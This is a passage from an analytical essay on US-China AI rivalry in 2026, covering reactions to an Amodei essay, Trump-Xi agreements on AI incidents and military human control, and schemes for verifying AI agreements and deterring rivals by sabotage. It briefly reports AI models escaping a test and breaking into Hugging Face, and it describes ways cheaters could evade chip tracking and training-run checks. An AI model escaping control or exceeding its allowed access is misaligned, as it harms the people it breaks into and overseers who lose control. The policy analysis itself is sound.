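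The phrase "unilateral disarmament" better fits a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the day Stanley spoke, which would pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. An American law cannot stop Chinese companies from training models in China, so the bill alone would hold back only one side. But Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, argued that critics wrongly accuse pause advocates of surrendering to China, since most advocates want a mutual pause.

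Alexander also argued that ordinary safety rules would slow American companies only a little. A rule that slowed the leader by 2 per cent would take 50 years to use up a 12-month lead. If the slowdown really is that small, this is a good defence of outside evaluators and tests before release. It does not apply to the speed limits in Amodei's second step, because they are meant to slow development.

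Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the American side in talks with China about AI, had a different complaint. Amodei had cited him as agreeing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. On 21 September Bessent criticised AI companies that warned of a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe while lobbying for protection from liability, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. He thought this protection would help the companies and hurt the public. The criticism is fair, but it concerns who should pay for an accident. It gives no reason to think the risk is lower than the companies say, and if it is not lower, a slowdown may still be justified.

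### Objections in Beijing

The state newspaper Global Times responded on 13 September with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of "containment provisions". It accused Amodei of wanting to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global AI governance. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt that governance.

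The charge of containment is largely accurate. Amodei wanted restrictions that he expected to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, and they would hold China back whether or not they also made AI safer. The charge of exclusion is much weaker, because he wrote that slowing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". In his plan, Chinese officials would help negotiate the third step, though during or after an American effort to put China further behind.

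Trump feared that the slowdown would help China catch up, and the Global Times feared that the plan's chip controls would keep China down. The slowdown would shrink the American lead and the controls would widen it, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. If the controls slowed China by as much as American companies slowed themselves, the lead would stay the same and neither fear would come true.

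Chinese officials also had fears that the editorial did not convey. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. He named capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. From Beijing, the American lead that Amodei regarded as a safety margin looks like a threat, just as the Royal Navy did from Berlin. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, speaking to WYSO, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to work with it on safety while restricting China's access to computing power.

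The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's answer, that a wider lead could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to seek an agreement from a position of strength. But Amodei expected serious danger within six to twelve months and wanted an extra year or two to prepare, while the lead was supposed to widen over three to five years. If he was right about the danger, an agreement that waited for the wider lead would come too late. He allowed for taking the steps out of order, so narrow agreements could come first. But American negotiators would not yet have the wider lead, and China would enter the talks under restrictions that give it less reason to trust them.

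Chips are also the obvious thing for the United States to offer, as it offered in 1922 to leave most of its Pacific islands unfortified. Amodei chose to keep the chips, but selling China more of them in return for limits on their use might make a freeze acceptable in Beijing. If the limits failed, the sale would speed up China's AI development, so the offer would be only as safe as the means of checking compliance.

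### Whether a Chinese lead would mean defeat

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he criticized Amodei's reason. Amodei had written that if projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party took the lead, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard thought Amodei had not shown how this would happen.

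A country can lead in the scores of its best model, cyberattack, robotics or getting AI into factories, and different countries may lead in each. An American company may have the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October, but neither lead wins a war, because drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard's example of a lead that would matter is Chinese systems being able to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair. The United States would then be in real danger, regardless of how the two countries' models ranked.

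His distinction also shows a weakness in the arithmetic, which treats the lead as a single number. The United States might be 18 months ahead in one kind of AI and six months behind in another, so slowing both would shrink its lead in the first and put it further behind in the second. A government that wanted to use its lead to slow down safely would have to ask what new things each ability would let a rival do, and for how long. With drones, the number of factories may matter more than the quality of the model, but a few months might matter a great deal in cyberattack, where a new model can be useful within days.

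Bauschard's other main objection is that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, but Bauschard says he assumes that the same systems will obey their governments when he turns to China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first warns that Chinese projects would risk losing control and only then considers what they could do if they avoided it. Amodei does contradict himself about American companies. He wrote that they "are carefully preventing" these risks, but his essay was prompted by American models that had escaped from a test, and he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. If American companies cannot yet control their models reliably, an American lead offers less protection than he suggested.

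Bauschard also shares the worry that a large American lead could provoke an attack. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Such an attack would be a response to the lead that chip controls are meant to produce. This weakens the claim that the United States must avoid falling behind China whatever the consequences, though it doesn't show that falling behind would be harmless.

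### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments had started talking about AI before Amodei's essay, so the agreements that followed were not simply a response to it. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, spent 12 hours in Manhattan working out the details. Trump entered the summit with no intention of slowing AI development. He wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

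At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement, which refers to AI as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two agreements from the Chinese side. Bessent had said the next task was to define shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and terrorists using AI to develop bioweapons.

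The channel could be useful even though it restrains nobody. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might well have taken it for an American attack, and a prompt warning from Washington could have prevented retaliation. The United States would have given up very little by sending one. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and Chinese officials did not answer after the balloon incident in 2023. A company must also notice what its models have done and tell its own government before that government can send a warning.

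Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Describing the result to CNBC the next day, Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes both remarks, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports the agreement.

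These are very different commitments. The first would cover a single shot by an air-defence gun. Under the second, a general could approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose thousands of targets during the day. Even the first would not settle whether a person must approve each target or only be able to intervene. Most public information about the agreement comes from Bessent. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's more general position that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

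Still, the agreement goes beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like that one, the new agreement in its narrower form has the advantage that neither country gives up anything it wants. Few governments would let software start a major war on its own, so each country has reason to comply even if it cannot verify that the other does. Compliance would therefore reveal little about whether either government would accept a limit that required it to give up something it wants.

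On 20 November Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". This was a considerable change from September, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But he gave no details of the guardrails or of when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent had earlier said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies had to keep their lead.

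As far as either government has disclosed, neither the September nor the November agreement limits how fast a country may develop AI, how much computing power its companies may use, or whether AI may do the research for its own successors. Neither agreement bans fully autonomous weapons. The United States also conceded nothing on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The two governments have so far agreed to exchange information and to follow a rule that each could follow even if the other did not.

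Amodei's first step has made more progress than his third. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House has advocated similar steps for the whole industry. In it, Amodei welcomes the incident channel but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He now wants Congress to require evaluators and risk assessments and to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Unless China accepted limits that American officials could check, how long the United States could keep its own would again depend on the size of its lead.

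## Proposals for restraint that a rival can check

Premise 4 of the racing argument, that nobody can check whether a rival is keeping a promise to stop, was true of the uninspected ban on biological weapons but not of the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. AI falls in between, because researchers have worked out how governments could check an agreement but nobody has yet built most of the equipment. Others have proposed ways to rely less on checking, either by arranging things so that breaking a promise would hurt the country that broke it or by threatening to sabotage any country that tries to win the race.

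### What there is to count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show what is missing for AI. No instrument can measure whether a model will do harm, and experts cannot yet tell by examining its inner workings. A finished model is also a file that its owner can copy in minutes.

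Building a leading model is much harder to hide, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, along with data centres, electricity and staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chose to count the chips. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space. An inspector would then have four questions to answer:

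1. Did each computing job that the developer declared really happen as described?
2. Does the resulting model obey the agreed rule, for example by passing a safety test?
3. Did the known data centres do anything else?
4. Are there large groups of chips that nobody declared?

A rival that wants to cheat will do so in whatever way inspectors are worst at detecting. Perfect monitoring of every known data centre is little use if the rival can build another one in secret.

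### Registering and locating chips

A chip register deals with the fourth question. The manufacturer records each chip's identity and buyer, owners report every move, and inspectors check random samples until the chips are destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres, which would make the register less important. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips because rogue data centres are hard to detect. Baker and colleagues note that a government could build one underwater or spread its training over many small sites. Their caution seems right, because satellite pictures could miss a hidden data centre.

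Chips could also report their own location:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.
4. Several servers together can establish which country the chip is in.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to a signal to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up to make the chip seem closer. A smuggler could extract the key and answer from somewhere else, or switch the chip off, so someone has to investigate chips that stop replying. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) finds that these signals, backed by physical inspections, are the best method available. It describes the likely cost as feasible but not trivial, and says the results would serve as leads for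 investigators. The secrets at risk are fairly modest compared with the locations of nuclear bases, which the United States and the Soviet Union once disclosed to each other.

This method may soon serve another purpose. The Chip Security Act would require exported American AI chips to have a way to show whether smugglers have diverted them to places such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence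 package, which Congress still has to pass.

The Chip Security Act would not verify a treaty, because it would not give Beijing information about chips in Texas or Washington information about chips that Huawei makes and uses in China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also found that the version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" inspections, which an owner who knows the date can evade by moving the chips beforehand.

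### Monitoring large training runs

The same chip can run an existing model for customers or help train a more powerful one, so knowing where a chip is does not reveal how it is being used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would separate these uses by limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Large-scale training needs very fast connections between many chips, while running an existing model usually needs less. Inspectors could also monitor a building's power draw, heat and network traffic from outside. These signs may show whether chips are being used for training, but they are too coarse to show whether that training is permitted.

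Baker and colleagues describe a finer check for the first and third questions. The developer declares its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. A trusted computer then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether it gets the same results. If the developer invented 5 per cent of the stretches and the computer repeats 60 of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. This assumes that a fake fails when repeated, but a clever cheat may be able to design fakes that pass.

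Inspectors can use power sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did in total, then subtract the declared jobs to find any undeclared work. Suppose 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, which makes 900,000 chip-days, and the declared jobs account for 810,000. The missing 90,000 would be enough to keep 1,000 chips busy for the whole period. But if the estimate is accurate only to within 5 per cent, a country with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000. More sensors would reduce the error, but putting one on every chip would mean making and installing millions.

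Repeating a run means handling the model, the developer's most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting side provides the machines so that it can trust the answer, and the developer controls what leaves the building so that little more than "pass" or "fail" gets out. Sensors could also hide spying equipment, so both sides would have to agree on a simple open design and take random samples apart.

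There are two other ways to see inside a data centre. Devices on the cables could record a sample of the data that chips exchange, but the strongest version would require engineers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Or the chips could keep signed records of their own work, which would give the most detailed view. But researchers have repeatedly broken the security features this relies on. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and a competitor's versions of these features. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

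Parts of this exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has used security features of this kind to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But in August 2026 the American think tank IFP judged that none of the main technologies was mature and that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors could start sooner. They can find missing chips, broken seals and rooms that are not on the plans by using sealed cameras and visits during construction, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. They cannot inspect a site nobody has told them about, and they may learn secrets during a visit, though escorts reduce that risk. A more speculative option is to send in an AI that both sides trust, let it report only whether the site complies, and then wipe its memory. IFP thinks that an agreement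 made today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down.

Staff can expose cheating of any kind. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them would report it. With 30 people, the chance would be 26 per cent. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, limited to agreed questions so that employees do not give away other secrets. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions.

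These methods need no new technology, but the assumption that people decide independently is very doubtful. A government can pick loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more than 287 people, and no senior scientist defected for well over a decade. AI is also taking over research work, so a future project may need fewer people. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, and IFP expects them to do much of the verification if governments make a deal before the technology is ready. But spying has no agreed limits, and a country that finds spies in its laboratories may not believe they came only to check a treaty.

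Even good checks will eventually fail as better methods reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose such a model takes 300,000 chip-months to train (100,000 chips for three months), and a cheat has hidden 5,000 chips. Training would take the cheat five years. But if better methods halve the computing needed every year, a cheat that waits two years needs only 75,000 chip-months and finishes 15 months later, or 39 months in total. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can only delay such a model while others prepare defences.

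### Promises that are expensive to break

A country can also try to reassure its rivals about what it would do if it won the race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. The aim is to keep a frightened rival from attacking before the lead becomes decisive, and they do not ask the United States to stop building AI.

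A government cannot prove its good intentions to a rival just by spending money. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a peaceful one. The peaceful government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would also gain dominance. The aggressive government could therefore match any payment the peaceful one would make, so the rival cannot tell from the payment which government it faces.

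A penalty that falls due only if the United States breaks its word works better. A penalty above 50 would make domination a bad bargain, and a government that kept its promise would never pay. Patell and Guest sort the possible measures by when the cost arises:

| Measure | When the country pays | AI example | Patell and Guest's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, repeated in the rules that developers write for their models | Worth doing, but damage to its reputation is probably too small a penalty |
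| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making models follow those rules | Poorly suited, because an aggressor would pay too |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research year after year | Similar problem |
| Reducible costs | Now, with the money back if it keeps its promise | AI chips housed in a country that could seize them, while Americans use them remotely | Among the more promising, but the stake might have to be enormous |
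| Foreclosure guarantees | It gives up the ability to break its promise | "Active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Fully reassuring if rivals believed it, but very hard to build and to verify |

Superintelligence could weaken all of these measures by making their penalties matter less. Losing a billion dollars of chips hurts today, but might mean little to a government that dominates the world. That government might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. Intentions may also change, even under the same president, once dominance is within reach.

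Active shields avoid the question of intentions, but a rival would still have to be sure that the United States had no other weapons capable of a first strike, and that nobody could make the shield detect an attack that wasn't happening. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything so drastic today.

Smaller measures may be enough to stop a rival from attacking if it is unsure what will happen. Suppose the rival would lose 100 from American domination and 10 from a preventive war, so it attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 10 per cent. It sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then gain one, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The combined chance of domination is 12.5 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower the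 last figure to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 7.5 per cent and the rival does not attack. This is the best argument for combining several weak signals, though a rival may also take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium, which they consider toothless without verification, and an American attempt at monopoly. They expect countries to stop each other by force if necessary, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country that came close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system, so the rivals would disable the project first. Knowing this, nobody would try. The example they give of an escalation ladder has five steps:

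1. Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. If sabotage cuts the racer's payoff to 1, racing is the worse choice against a rival that holds back when the chance of sabotage is above one in three. Sabotage has to be more reliable when the prize is larger. If winning the race were worth 40, the chance would have to be about 95 per cent.

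One objection is that a country may not notice the rival's project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy, and that a single unknown flaw in office or phone software would be enough to spy on most of them. They add that the threat of sabotage gives countries leverage to demand inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this arrangement works only if security is strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Security also has to stay that way while AI improves both attack and defence.

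A developer could also put its data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. They also suggest that governments agree not to fortify data centres. Their reply is reasonable for physical fortification but weaker for better software security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

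Miscalculation is the more worrying objection. A government might attack a data centre that only serves ordinary customers, or mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspectors who can tell dangerous projects from everyday services. These measures would help, but secret sabotage conflicts with them. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that training runs often fail on their own, because this hides an attack. But a government that doesn't know it was attacked is not deterred, and one whose training run fails on its own may blame a rival.

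Katzke and Futerman want states to agree on verification before anyone attacks. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, and inspection has worked before under those conditions. Their assumption about the project was more plausible in 2024 than in 2026, by which time companies were using AI to speed up their own research and could do that work on the chips that served customers.

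### What the side that moves first could lose

Suppose a country adopts one of these proposals and its rival cheats, or ignores the gesture and builds in secret. The proposals differ greatly in how much the country would lose and how soon it would find out:

| Proposal | Loss if the rival cheats | How soon the country would know |
|---|---|---|
| Registering its chips | Some secrecy and the cost of the system, but no progress in AI | At the next signal or inspection, for registered chips only |
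| Stopping large training runs, with verification | The progress it gives up before it restarts | Perhaps weeks or months at a known data centre, once the equipment works, but possibly years at a hidden one |
| Making a public vow | Very little | No sooner than without the vow |
| Placing chips abroad | The chips, if the host turns against it | At once if the host cuts off access, but no sooner if the rival builds in secret |
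| Giving up offensive weapons | Possibly its ability to deter the rival | Perhaps never, without verification |
| Relying on sabotage | Possibly everything, if it cannot find or disable the rival's project | When its spies find out, which may be too late |

A country can lose the most by relying on sabotage, even though it looks like the toughest policy. If a government counts on sabotaging its rival's project, and so does not race itself, it has no defence if the project is too well hidden or protected. A verified halt is safer as long as the country can still catch up with a rival that cheats. If it can restart at full speed, it falls behind by roughly one month for each month the cheating goes unnoticed. Monitoring that takes two months to detect cheating is therefore good enough only if a two-month lead is harmless.

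Information about the rival matters even for proposals that seem not to need it. A government threatening sabotage has to know what to target, and an active shield can reassure only those able to inspect it. Developing ways to check is therefore a useful first step whichever proposal a government prefers, and it does not require anyone to slow down. IFP wants the United States to build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify, let experts try to cheat the checks, and use its talks with China to prepare joint measures. Project Vela, the American programme to detect Soviet violations of the 1963 test ban, is a precedent. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could provide some experience on a smaller scale. If China refused to take part, the United States would have spent some money and perhaps revealed a few secrets, but its companies would have lost no time. Until the verification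 equipment works, a country that stopped large training runs in return for a rival's promise would have to rely mainly on inspectors, defectors and spies.
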